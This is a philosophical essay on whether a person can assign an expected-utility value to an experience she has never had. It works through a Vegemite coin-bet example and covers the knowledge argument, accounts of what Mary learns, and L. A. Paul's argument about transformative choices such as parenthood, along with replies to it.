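# Preferences over experiences one has never had, and expected-utility accounts of outcome value

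## Preferences, expected utility and the value of undergoing an outcome

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. To apply it, a person needs a number for how good each possible outcome of her choice would be. Some outcomes are good or bad mainly because of what it is like to live through them, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can supply that number for an experience she has never had. Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, uses a bet on a coin flip to illustrate much of the difficulty. If the coin lands heads, the chooser gets a slice of toast with Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread she has never tasted. If it lands tails, she loses £1. She can also decline the bet.

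To use the theory she has to take the choice apart. Betting and declining are her acts. Heads and tails are the states of the world, which she does not control, and an act together with a state makes an outcome, such as having bet and seen heads. A preference is a comparison: to prefer one option to another is to judge it more desirable, or more worth choosing. Her credence in a state is how strongly she believes that it will come about, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her utility for an outcome is a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is then the sum of the utilities it might lead to, each multiplied by her credence that it will:

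$$EU(A) = \sum_{S} P(S \,\|\, A) \times U(A \,\&\, S)$$

Here $P(S \,\|\, A)$ is her credence in state $S$ on the supposition that she performs act $A$, and $U(A \,\&\, S)$ is her utility for the outcome of doing $A$ when $S$ holds. She ought to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose first that the spread is marmalade, which she has eaten for years. She values the toast at 4, losing the pound at −1 and not betting at 0, and she believes the coin is fair.

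| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet, with marmalade | 4 | −1 |
| Bet, with Vegemite | ? | −1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 |

The marmalade bet is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. Declining is worth 0, so she should bet. Replacing marmalade with Vegemite changes only one cell, the utility of betting and seeing heads. She knows the odds and what losing a pound means to her, but this utility, *x*, depends largely on a taste she has no access to. The bet is now worth 0.5*x* − 0.5, which is above zero exactly when *x* is above 1. She therefore doesn't need a precise figure for *x*, but she does need to know whether the toast would please her more than losing a pound would bother her. If she would like Vegemite as much as marmalade, the bet is worth 1.5 again. If *x* is −3, the bet is worth −2 and she should decline.

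### Where the numbers come from

The utility of 4 for marmalade also needs some defence because, as Lara Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*, it is not clear that people have introspective access to their precise utilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from a person's preferences among lotteries, without relying on introspection.

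The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays to illustrate how choices between lotteries can measure utility. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

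The same procedure produces the marmalade figure. The worst outcome, losing the pound, is assigned a utility of −1, and the best, a good restaurant dinner, is assigned 9. If the chooser is indifferent between toast with marmalade and an even chance of the dinner or the loss, the toast's utility is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.

The two end points are a matter of convention, as with temperature scales. Multiplying every utility in the marmalade bet by 4 and adding 1 gives the bet an expected utility of 7 and declining a utility of 1, so the bet is still the better choice. The relative distances between outcomes are not conventional, and a ranking alone cannot replace them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with two even-chance gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble averages 3 and the second 2.5. If the numbers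 record only an order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and then the second gamble would average 5 and be the better one. A number also can't be carried from one person's scale to another's without further assumptions. Two people can agree about every lottery among the three cities even if one thinks Cardiff would be wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad of the three. This limit matters when someone hopes to fill in her own blank cell from what other people report.

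Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two options (completeness). If she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). For any outcome ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her (continuity). Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both sides of a comparison does not change which side she prefers (independence). Continuity guarantees that the question about the lottery has an answer, but not that the person can find it. If someone asks our chooser what chance of the dinner would be as good as Vegemite toast, she may well say 40 per cent, which would put the toast at 3. But she gave that answer without drawing on the taste of Vegemite, and it is unclear whether she has reported her utility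 or guessed at it.

The method itself is also open to doubt when the outcome is momentous. Petronella Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that risk is sometimes part of what makes an experience worth having. Her clearest case is mountaineering, where without the danger the climber would have a different and perhaps lesser experience. If chances can have value of their own, a lottery's value may not come only from its prizes, and the point at which a person becomes indifferent no longer measures the value of the prize alone. Randell thinks the same holds of some life-changing choices, such as becoming a teacher. She reports that Pettigrew concedes that willingness to take risks does not always track strength of desire, though he expects it to do so most of the time. That is surely good enough for valuing toast, but less obviously so for valuing a career.

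### What the outcome is worth having for

The toast and the pound go into the sum as numbers on one scale, but the chooser cares about them for different reasons. She values the toast for its taste. L. A. Paul, the philosopher whose work set off the present debate, uses the term *subjective value* for the value an outcome has because of what it is like to live through it. People also care about some outcomes regardless of what it is like to live through them. A man can rank leaving money to a hospital that will open after his death above leaving it to a cousin, even though he will never experience the result. Someone who repays a loan because she promised to does not need to consider how repaying it will feel.

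Choosing whether to have a child involves some values that depend on what the experience is like and others that don't. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) notes that a prospective parent may want to pass on some of her DNA, or may worry about another person's effect on the environment, and can weigh both without knowing what having a child is like. Paul argues that she still can't work out the outcome's overall value, because life with the child might be so good or so bad for her that it swamps the satisfaction of having left a genetic imprint. Paul grants that the other considerations could instead swamp the value of the experience, and that her argument would then not apply.

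Suppose, for example, that the bet is changed so that heads wins both the toast and £20. A chooser who is confident that no mouthful of anything on toast could be bad enough to cancel out £20 can set the taste aside and consider the money. She still doesn't know what the toast tastes like, but she can put a lower bound on the value of tasting it. According to Paul, a prospective parent can't do the same because she has no reasonable way to restrict the range of values that parenthood might have for her.

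Felipe Pereira's *Transformative Experiences* reports that Antti Kauppinen, and Krister Bykvist with H. Orri Stefánsson, give feeling a smaller role in an outcome's value. They argue that its expected value depends mainly on how objectively valuable the agent takes it to be, and a childless person might grasp much of that in advance. Paul replies that the felt part cannot be separated so neatly, because real love involves conscious experience, and valuing love or friendship without it is, in her phrase, a "weird sort of zombification". She seems right about love. But a parent may also care that her child flourishes long after she herself is dead, and she can value that in the way the man values his hospital. How much of an outcome's value an agent cannot assign in advance therefore varies with the outcome and the person. Vegemite toast is a useful example because its value lies almost entirely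 in the experience of eating it.

### What would make a preference reliable

To ask whether the chooser has a reliable preference about Vegemite toast is to ask several things at once, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether she has a determinate preference at all. Completeness requires her to have one, but many philosophers doubt that rationality does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people reach the age of sixty, where a sensible person might have no view. A common, weaker requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is only that she could fill in the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself. Under this requirement a gap is not a failure of rationality, but it leaves no preference for a utility to represent.

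She might also have a determinate preference but be unable to know what it is. People learn their preferences about familiar things by imagining them. In Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (2017), someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream remembers both, imagines eating each, and so learns how much she values them. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), an early source of the Vegemite example, David Lewis observes that a person who knows the taste can "easily and reliably predict" whether he would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He has no such method before the first helping, which puts him in a minor version of the position of Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has never seen red.

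Lastly, a person can be clear about what she prefers even though the experience would change that preference. Pettigrew imagines someone who values time with friends above time with family and is deciding whether to adopt a child. She knows what she prefers now, and she knows that she will come to prefer the reverse if she adopts. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches something that only having it could teach, and *personally transformative* if it changes a person's core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* treats a first taste of Vegemite as probably transformative only in the epistemic sense, and parenthood as the standard example of both. In the reverse of Pettigrew's case, someone who would dislike Vegemite every day of her life has a stable preference but cannot report it until she tries some.

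Paul's challenge is primarily about knowledge, though she also worries about preferences that do not last. Some philosophers accept that the chooser does not know an outcome's utility, but think she can still choose rationally by treating it as one more uncertainty. Others think she cannot yet conceive of all the outcomes she would need to have preferences about. Those who hold that the utility is indeterminate would say that there is not yet any fact about it for her to know. A survey in which most parents say they are glad to have had children might help a childless person predict her own reaction, but it would not show that she has a settled preference now.

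How much any of these failures matters depends on what one takes utilities to be. A *realist* takes them to be mental states that explain a person's preferences. A *constructivist* takes them to be a summary of preferences she already has. Buchak distinguishes the question of whether preferences define utility from the question of whether utility is psychologically real, and notes that functionalists answer yes to both. The most important question for the present dispute is whether utility explains preference or the reverse. Paul assumes a realist view, on which utility corresponds to something like the strength of a person's preference or her sense of how good an outcome is, so a chooser who does not know an outcome's utility lacks what her preference should be based on. A constructivist starts from the preference instead, and can defend the theory on that basis.

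It also depends on what decision theory is used for. On the *deliberative* view, the theory guides the agent's reasoning, while on the *evaluative* view it is a standard for judging only her choice. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who ought to take an umbrella, because rain is likely and he hates getting wet. He does take one, but only because he follows the rule of dressing as much like Mary Poppins as he can. He is fully rational on the evaluative view but not on the deliberative view, since his decision had nothing to do with the expected utility of his options. Similarly, someone who accepts the Vegemite bet because she likes the sound of the word passes the evaluative test if the toast is in fact worth more than 1 to her. She fails the deliberative test, which requires her to reason from a number she does not have. And if there is no fact about what the toast is worth to her, a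 realist cannot apply even the evaluative test.

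## What can be known about an experience without having it

The chooser has no utility value for Vegemite toast because she has never tasted Vegemite. Whether she could find one by reading, asking others or imagining the taste depends on what a first taste would teach her. Most philosophical writing on that question comes from a separate dispute over whether the world is entirely physical.

### Jackson's knowledge argument

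Frank Jackson put forward the argument in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) and returned to it in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986). Mary is a scientist of the future, when people have discovered all the physical facts. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned those facts from lectures on a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. With its steps set out roughly as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, the argument runs:

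1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical truth.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a truth, and she could not have deduced it from the physical truths by reasoning alone.
4. If physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, were correct, she could have deduced it.
5. So physicalism is false.

Jackson defended step 4 with an example about water. Nobody can deduce that water covers most of the planet just from the premise that H₂O does. The deduction works once we add that H₂O is the clear, nearly tasteless stuff that fills the lakes. A complete physical description ought to contain every such addition, so Mary should have been able to deduce what seeing red is like. Some physicalists reject this step, and Jackson himself gave up the argument in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism.

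Someone deciding whether to try Vegemite needs only step 2, the claim that the experience teaches something. Her problem doesn't require a Mary who knows everything. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, points out that Paul often works with an "ordinary Mary" who has a normal person's knowledge of brains and colours. This matters because Daniel Dennett rejects step 2 on the ground that we underestimate what complete physical knowledge would give Mary. If someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she could scan her own brain, recognise the state that other people are in when they see blue, and detect the trick. Dennett may be right about a Mary with complete physical knowledge, but that is little help to someone who knows only what the Vegemite label says.

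### What Mary gains

The simplest view is that Mary gains information. Several possibilities about how red looks were open to her in the room, and seeing the tomato rules out all but one. Ordinary speech supports this view, since she might well say that she had always wondered what it was like to see red and that now she knows. Cath takes this remark to show that she has learned a fact that answers her question. Brian Loar similarly argued that Mary can now reason that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*, and that only something true or false can figure in such reasoning.

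The main objection to the information view is that it conflicts with physicalism, because if Mary already had every physical fact, her new information must concern something non-physical. Lewis thought a physicalist could not even grant that there are possibilities alike in every respect physicalists recognise but different in some other way. This gives physicalists a reason to look for another account, but it doesn't show that Mary learns no fact, and someone not committed to physicalism can accept the information view as it stands.

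Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed instead that she gains abilities. In the talk that became *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis identified knowing what an experience is like with being able to remember, imagine and recognise it; Nemirow mentioned only imagining. This *ability hypothesis* is attractive because it explains without mystery why lectures don't help. Lectures don't teach people to use chopsticks either, and nobody concludes from this that using chopsticks involves non-physical facts. Lewis also described a device with two parts. One stores descriptions and reasons with them. The other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to, so that it can recognise the pattern later. We have no reason to expect the device to make a template from a description alone. When it is exposed to the pattern, it gains an ability but no information, and Lewis suggested that people might be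 rather like this device.

Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, attacks the chopsticks comparison. Someone can't learn to ride a bicycle in a classroom, he argues, because a learner has to match one feeling with the bicycle's starting to topple and another with its staying upright, and she can't do this until she has had the feelings. Experienced chopstick users likewise go by how the sticks feel in the hand, while beginners have to watch them. If so, these skills depend on knowing what certain sensations are like, which is what the ability hypothesis was supposed to explain. Coleman is willing to grant that Mary gains only abilities, but he argues that she may have had to learn a fact to gain them, so the hypothesis leaves the original question open. A defender of Lewis could answer that noticing the feeling of toppling is already an exercise of the ability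 to recognise it, not a prior piece of knowledge, but this needs an argument that the chopsticks comparison doesn't provide.

Earl Conee objected to the ability hypothesis with a version of Mary who has no visual imagination. Conee says that when she looks at the tomato, she plainly knows what it is like to see red, although she can't imagine the colour or call it to mind afterwards. Nemirow replied that taking away her imagination may also take away the knowledge. Cath doubts that this meets the objection, since Conee agrees that the knowledge and the ability to imagine normally go together and denies only that they must. Conee himself thinks Mary gains *acquaintance* with the experience, which requires only having it and noticing it. This explains why nobody can pass the knowledge on by describing the experience.

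Conee's appeal to acquaintance may explain too little, however. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "acquaintance" sometimes means a kind of knowledge and sometimes just having an experience. If Conee means just having an experience, he has said only that Mary has a new one when she leaves the room, which nobody denied. If he means a kind of knowledge, it is unclear why it shouldn't include any facts. Mary's remark about what she had always wondered is also a difficulty for his account, because becoming acquainted with a colour doesn't by itself answer a question.

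Grzankowski and Tye argue in *What Acquaintance Teaches* that to know what seeing red is like, Mary must know an answer to that question, and her reason for believing it must be her own acquaintance with red. They support this with a story about forgetting. Mary sees red while a machine records her brain activity, and she thinks that the experience is amazing. Scientists then erase her memory of the episode and fit her with lenses that block colour. Later she watches the recording, takes the person on the screen for a friend, hears her call the experience amazing, and believes her. Mary now has the same true belief about the same experience, but she no longer knows what the experience is like, because she holds the belief on someone else's word.

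Other kinds of knowledge don't usually depend so much on how they were acquired. A person who knows that Jerry ate the cake knows who ate the cake, however she found out. Grzankowski and Tye accept the contrast and compare Mary with a man who has read everything about skiing but doesn't know how to ski until he has spent ten days on the slopes. The comparison is not decisive, because one could also say that the man simply lacked the skill. Grzankowski and Tye do give Lewis's abilities a role, though, since people who can recall, imagine and identify a taste stay acquainted with it when they aren't tasting it. Someone who has lost those abilities may remember that she loved a childhood sweet but no longer know what it tasted like.

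The remaining account is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. A woman can know that the man at the bar is armed without knowing that her landlord is armed, even if they are the same man, because she lacks one way of thinking about that fact. Similarly, Mary knew all about the experience of red under a scientific description, and on seeing the tomato she acquires a *phenomenal concept*, a way of thinking about the experience that (on the usual version) only someone who has had it can possess. This lets a physicalist agree that Mary gains knowledge without admitting any non-physical facts. However, the new concept has to account for how much she seems to learn, and David Chalmers suspects that any concept rich enough to do that would bring in something non-physical.

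Grzankowski and Tye deny that there are concepts only people who have had an experience can have. They rely on Tyler Burge's example of a patient who complains of arthritis in his thigh. He has the concept of arthritis despite his mistake, because he will accept the doctor's correction that it occurs only in joints. Mary, before she has seen any colours, can argue with her friends about which paint to use for warning signs, and she too will accept correction. So she already has the concept of red. This shows that she shares the public concept, but it doesn't obviously show that people who have seen red have no further concept of their own.

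### Knowing in part

All these accounts tend to treat Mary's knowledge as something she either has or lacks. Cath thinks that two plausible ideas are in tension. One is that nobody knows what an experience is like without having had it. The other is that knowing what it is like means knowing an answer to a question, and people can usually pass answers on. Karl Marlantes, a veteran of the Vietnam War, wrote a book to tell people who have never fought, including young people thinking of enlisting, what it is like to go to war. The first idea implies that he could not succeed, while the second suggests that he could.

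Cath's solution combines an answer with Lewis's abilities, and allows that people can have more or less of both. A veteran who can recall how combat felt has what Cath calls gold knowledge. An ambulance officer who has seen terrible injuries and felt her own reactions to them can use those memories when she reads Marlantes, so she has silver knowledge. A reader with no similar experience can still learn true answers, for instance that combat can bring elation as well as fear, and so has bronze knowledge. Cath regards this ranking as a rule of thumb, and the order can reverse. A man with severe aphantasia, who can form hardly any mental images, may have looked round a room many times and still be worse at imagining that experience than someone with a vivid imagination who has only seen a photograph of the room.

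Lee (2023), in *Knowing What It's Like*, goes further and argues that all such knowledge lies on a spectrum from more exact to more approximate. Cath recounts one of Lee's cases, in which having an experience is not enough to give someone precise knowledge of what it is like. Ms Scarlet, who like Mary has lived without colour, spends five minutes looking at a hundred labelled chips in different shades of red. When she then has to pick out scarlet without the labels, she does badly. She repeats this every day and gradually improves. On day 5 she knows roughly what seeing scarlet is like, and by day 100 she may know exactly.

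The spectrum also includes people who have never had the experience. Lewis never tasted Vegemite, but Lee argues, against the majority view, that he still had some knowledge of what it is like. In *Objective Phenomenology*, Lee (2022) maintains that someone can understand facts purely about the structure of an experience without having had one of that kind. Plausibly, one such fact is that red is more like orange than like green. Mary can learn this in her room, but she doesn't learn from it how any of these colours looks.

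### Imagination and testimony

Amy Kind calls one way of extending this knowledge *imaginative scaffolding*. A person starts from experiences she has had and adds, removes or alters parts until she approximates the one she wants to imagine. In an example from Coleman, someone who has tasted both wasabi and chips can imagine chips with wasabi and predict, though not with certainty, that she wouldn't like them. Kind thinks imagining parenthood differs from this only in degree. Someone might start from babysitting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other starting points philosophers have suggested: caring for a much younger sibling, raising a cat, or going without sleep and money as a graduate student.

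Paul has replied to Elizabeth Harman's sibling case that such a person may know what parenthood is like, and that becoming a parent would then not be epistemically transformative for her. This preserves the definition of a transformative experience, but it also means that whether someone faces Paul's problem depends on what she has already lived through as well as on the experience she is considering.

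Even with good materials for imagining an experience, a person can combine them wrongly. Before Grzankowski first tried Marmite, a British relative of Vegemite, he expected a salty, beefy flavour, and he and Tye report that this was "not at all what he got". Nomy Arpaly blames many such failures on details that never occur to us. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. She argues that we also trust our imaginations too much and so dismiss people who know better, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative's account of the illness. Arpaly thinks nothing about experience makes it impossible in principle to imagine. Her examples are persuasive about how people go wrong, but anyone could use facts about giraffes to work out that the coffee would be cold, and it is doubtful that anyone could work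 out the taste of Vegemite in the same way.

Scaffolding works only for experiences that have parts. Exploring Tokyo has many, such as a crowded crossing and then a quiet back street, which a person can imagine one after another. Some experiences may have no parts, and then a person's other experiences would give her nothing to start from. Seeing red is the usual candidate, though Cath notes Kind's caution that apparently simple experiences may turn out to have more structure than we thought. Oddly, then, a chooser might get further in imagining parenthood than in imagining the taste of Vegemite, even though she has much more to lose by getting parenthood wrong.

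The hardest case is a missing sense. Paul imagines a saxophonist, blind from birth, who could gain sight through surgery. He can learn what colours do and how they relate to one another, but sounds and textures give him very little to help him imagine seeing. Lewis allowed that magic or some future neurosurgery might give a person the ability to imagine an experience without having had it. Without such an intervention, even philosophers who think people can imagine much that they haven't experienced tend to struggle with this case. Cath accepts that the gap between senses is probably too wide for imagination to bridge, but he denies that the case is typical. Going to war, moving country and becoming a parent all involve feelings that most adults have had in some form.

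Testimony can't give someone the ability to imagine an experience, but it can help correct their attempt. Someone who had pictured combat as continuous terror can revise that picture after reading Marlantes's account of elation. The chooser must still work out whether she resembles the speaker. In one of Cath's examples, Marama enjoys caving and knows what it is like for her. If she doesn't know that Bill has claustrophobia, she may sincerely tell him that he will feel as she does.

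Sarah Moss finds the same problem with statistics. Suppose that half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only one in ten of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is going to decline one can't take her own chance to be 50 per cent. On Moss's view, a woman who can't rule out that she belongs to the exceptional group doesn't *know* that her chance is 50 per cent either, even if the figure happens to be right for her. With parenthood, the relevant trait may be one that nobody has identified. This is a high standard, and people often act sensibly on statistics that don't meet it, but it explains why a large survey can leave someone unsure how its results apply to her. It is a further question whether she could know how good an experience would be for her without knowing what it is like, and the reply that treats her utility as ordinary uncertainty depends on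 the answer.

### What each account implies for valuing the toast

Jackson, Lewis and Conee were not writing about decision theory here, and what follows is an inference from their views, not something they state.

If tasting Vegemite gives the chooser information, her list of possible outcomes may be too coarse. Her table has one cell for "toast with Vegemite", but that cell covers several possible tastes, which she might value very differently. She can divide the cell by description, into toast she would enjoy and toast she wouldn't, but she can't list the tastes themselves because she can't yet tell them apart in thought. Some philosophers have built a formal model of choice around possibilities that an agent cannot yet specify, and this account of Mary fits that model best.

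On the ability hypothesis, the list may already be complete. Lewis said that knowing what an experience is like does not eliminate any possibilities that were open before. Someone who had a full description of Vegemite but had never tasted it would lack only what he called "information in usable form". She couldn't imagine the taste, as an experienced eater can when deciding whether he wants a second helping. But she could still evaluate the outcome in other ways, such as asking people who share her tastes or considering how she has reacted to other salty, yeasty foods.

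There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, unlike Mary, who has a full description, an ordinary chooser lacks a good deal of plain information as well as the experience, so her list may be too coarse for reasons unrelated to Mary's case. Second, if Coleman is right, lacking an ability doesn't show that she lacks nothing else. To conclude that her list is complete, one also needs Lewis's claim that nobody learns a new fact in acquiring the ability.

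The acquaintance view gives a less definite result. If Conee is right, the chooser could know every fact about eating the toast without being acquainted with its taste, so the list could be complete here too. It is then unclear whether she must be acquainted with the taste to value it. Grzankowski and Tye hold that Mary can know on good authority that seeing red is exciting without knowing what it is like. If valuing the toast is like knowing that seeing red is exciting, other people's reports could be enough. But if a utility has to rest on the chooser's own acquaintance, no number of reports would be enough, however reliable.

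The phenomenal-concept account adds no new facts, but it may still add outcomes to a choice, because preferences depend on how people think of things. The woman at the bar may be happy to buy a drink for the man beside her but unwilling to buy one for her landlord, even though they are the same man. If outcomes have to be distinguished as finely as the thoughts that a person's preferences respond to, a chooser who lacks the concept of a taste lacks some of the outcomes, just as she would if she lacked information. A physicalist and an opponent of physicalism could therefore disagree about Mary and still agree that the chooser's list of outcomes is incomplete.

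The bet is worth taking whenever *x*, the chooser's utility for the toast, is above 1. If knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, a rough idea of the taste may be enough to decide whether to bet. If she can work out from familiar foods that *x* is between 2 and 5, she should bet. If she can narrow it only to between −3 and 5, the range alone doesn't determine whether she should. A better idea of the taste need not produce a narrower range of utilities. Milk that has just turned tastes very much like fresh milk, yet most people would pay to avoid it. Similarly, a chooser could imagine Vegemite almost perfectly and still think *x* is above 1 when it is below, or the reverse.

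## Paul's argument that the value cannot be assigned in advance

Paul is concerned with people who can't imagine an experience at all. She thinks they have no rational grounds for giving it any value, and that prospective parents are in this position just as much as someone who has never tasted Vegemite. Paul made the argument in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) and in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. In outline, it runs:

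1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome her options might lead to, and she needs grounds for that value.
2. When she chooses by considering what her life would be like, an outcome's value depends largely on its subjective value.
3. She finds the subjective value by imagining what it would be like for her to live through the outcome.
4. She can't imagine an experience of a kind she has never had.
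5. So she can't assign a value to an outcome that contains such an experience.
6. So she can't work out the expected value of an option that might lead to that outcome, and on this basis she can't rationally choose the option or reject it.

The conclusion applies to refusing as well as accepting. Someone who stays childless because she thinks she would hate being a parent is also relying on a value she cannot assign in advance. But Paul is criticising only choices based on what the experience would be like. A couple who have a child because they need more hands on the farm can still be rational.

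Paul argues that a prospective parent can't determine the value with any accuracy at all. She doesn't ask for precision, but a guess isn't rational just because it turns out to be right. She compares the guess to an example from the decision theorist Paul Weirich, in which a man takes the train because he irrationally believes that his plane will crash. His decision maximises expected utility given his beliefs, but it is still irrational.

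In her view, switching to a rule designed for people who don't know the probabilities doesn't help either. *Maximin* selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and *maximax* the option whose best outcome is best, but both require values to compare. If a visitor to Australia must choose between toast with marmalade, which she values at 4, and toast with Vegemite, neither rule helps until she knows whether *x* is above 4. The coin bet is a partial exception, because maximin rules it out whatever *x* is, since she could lose a pound by betting and nothing by declining. But maximin would rule out the marmalade bet for the same reason, so this result has nothing to do with Vegemite.

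### From how it feels to what it is worth

Paul argues that someone who doesn't know how an experience will feel doesn't know its value either. Her example is Mary, who is deciding whether to leave her black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know how red will look, so she doesn't know whether seeing it will delight or terrify her. Even if she learned that it would frighten her, she still wouldn't know how intense the fear would be. Paul's argument requires only that Mary lack this knowledge, so Paul takes no side on whether Mary later gains a fact, an ability or a new way of thinking.

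Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, questions this link by asking what subjective value is. It might depend on the person's response, so that an experience is good for her if she likes how it feels. Then she can know that Vegemite toast will be good for her by knowing that she will like it, even if she doesn't know the taste. Or the feel might contribute value whether or not she likes it. Paul suggests this when she says that the value of tasting durian, a pungent fruit, depends partly on how intense the taste is. Bykvist objects that even wine experts don't think the best wine is the one with the most intense acidity and tannins.

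He seems right that someone who knows how much she will like a taste doesn't need to know exactly what it is like. But a first-time taster doesn't know how much she will like it either, so she has to predict her response. Bykvist considers this a milder problem, since the taster can divide her credence among several hypotheses about what she will like. Paul doubts that the taster has good enough evidence to do so.

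### Three assumptions

Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, traces Paul's challenge to three assumptions about rational choice. One is that utilities are real mental states that a person uses in deliberating. Paul says she adopts this realist reading for simplicity. She needs a theory of deliberation because she is asking whether people can rationally make the choice the way they ordinarily do. She acknowledges, however, that many decision theorists use decision theory only to evaluate choices, and Villiger points out that Paul's challenge has much less force against that use.

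John Collins argued that Paul's challenge works only if facts about utilities go beyond facts about preferences. Paul answered that someone who can't grasp an outcome also lacks a real preference about it, so giving up this realism about utilities may help less than Collins suggests.

Paul also assumes that subjective value is central to these choices, partly because of how her own culture treats them. Guides for prospective parents encourage them to ask whether a baby would add to an already happy life and how they see themselves in ten years. Paul thinks someone in an affluent Western society who ignored such questions would be rejecting a central part of the ordinary way of deciding. She also makes the assumption because the felt value might outweigh everything else.

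The remaining assumption is that the chooser has to find the subjective value by imagining the outcome herself. Paul thinks a choice made in any other way would generally not be authentic, and this is also her main objection to relying on statistics. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) accepts that expert advice can supply information about value that a person can't get for herself, but she thinks it can't give her an understanding of the life she is choosing. A woman who takes time off from a thriving career to have a child will probably earn less and advance more slowly, and Paul thinks that knowing what the new life is like could help her understand why she is willing to accept this.

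But people can judge the value of some experiences they have never had. Villiger, citing Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera, notes that a person can authentically refuse to have her legs amputated without anaesthetic. She doesn't need to have experienced it or to imagine it, because she can be sure it would be very bad. Whether a prospective parent can make a similar judgment depends on how far she can narrow the range of values that parenthood might have for her.

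### Swamping

Suppose everything a woman can already assess, such as her partner's wishes, the cost and the hope of passing on her genes, favours having a child by 10 points. Let *s* be the number of points that the felt quality of life with a child would add or subtract, compared with life without one. Having the child is better whenever *s* is above −10. She can ignore *s* if she knows it lies between −5 and 5, but not if it could be anywhere between −50 and 50.

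Her knowledge might then make little difference. Suppose that *s* is either 50 or −50, and let *p* be her credence that it is 50. The expected advantage of having a child is 10 + 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 40, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. Without the 10 points, it would be positive when *p* is above 0.5. So everything she knows moves the break-even point by only ten percentage points, and the choice depends mainly on a credence that Paul thinks she can't reasonably have. This can happen even if the felt value isn't extreme, as long as she can't rule out extreme values.

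Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, built a model to determine when the felt value could change a decision. A chooser gives each consideration a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then scores each option on each consideration from 0 to 1. In their example, a woman gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, money 0.35 and what parenthood would be like 0.25. Her partner very much wants a child, and money favours neither option. Before she considers how parenthood would feel, the totals are:

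- having a child: 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575
- remaining childless: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

Even if the felt side counted wholly against having a child, it would add only 0.25 to the second total, making it 0.425. She can therefore rationally choose to have a child without knowing what having one would be like. But if money counted wholly against having a child, the totals would be 0.4 and 0.35, and the felt side could determine which is higher. If the felt side's weight is above 0.5, it can outweigh everything else combined.

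Reuter and Messerli then asked 53 childless people to rate, from 0 to 10, how important six considerations would be in deciding whether to have a child. Imagining what parenthood would feel like averaged 7.68. Discussing it with a partner (8.66), cost (8.26) and consistency with other goals (7.85) averaged higher, but the differences among the four were not significant. When the researchers converted the ratings into weights, imagining parenthood received 17 per cent of the total. They didn't ask whether each consideration favoured or opposed having a child. They assumed that each counted wholly for or wholly against it, treated every combination equally, and calculated that people had about a 65 per cent chance of making a rational choice.

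Paul's cultural claim is about what people actually care about, so a survey can count against it, and this one does to some extent. It is much weaker evidence against swamping. Equal ratings across the six items would have given each about 17 per cent, so the figure partly reflects the length of the list. One of the items, reading about the pros and cons of having a baby, is a way of gathering information and not a feature of the outcome. In the model, the felt side also can't count for more than its weight, which people set before they know how good or bad the experience could be. A person choosing a restaurant for a business lunch might give the food a small weight, and then care about little else when the fish turns out to be rotten.

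Kauppinen considers felt value irrelevant to major life choices, which he thinks should build on a person's past and fit her commitments, so his objection doesn't depend on what people report. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, stress that Paul's conclusion depends on what she takes to be the cultural paradigm for rational choice. They call someone a *texture fetishist* if the exact texture of an experience largely determines its value for him.

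Bykvist imagines such a man consulting a crystal ball. He learns how happy and wealthy he would be as a parent, how pleasant he would find parenthood, and how happy the child would be, yet he can't assess the outcome because he still doesn't know the exact texture of the experience. Bykvist thinks people who need to know this are rare, and he is probably right. But the crystal ball tells the man how pleasant he would find parenthood, which an ordinary prospective parent doesn't know. The example shows that she can assess the outcome without knowing its exact texture, but leaves open whether she can do so without predicting how pleasant it would be.

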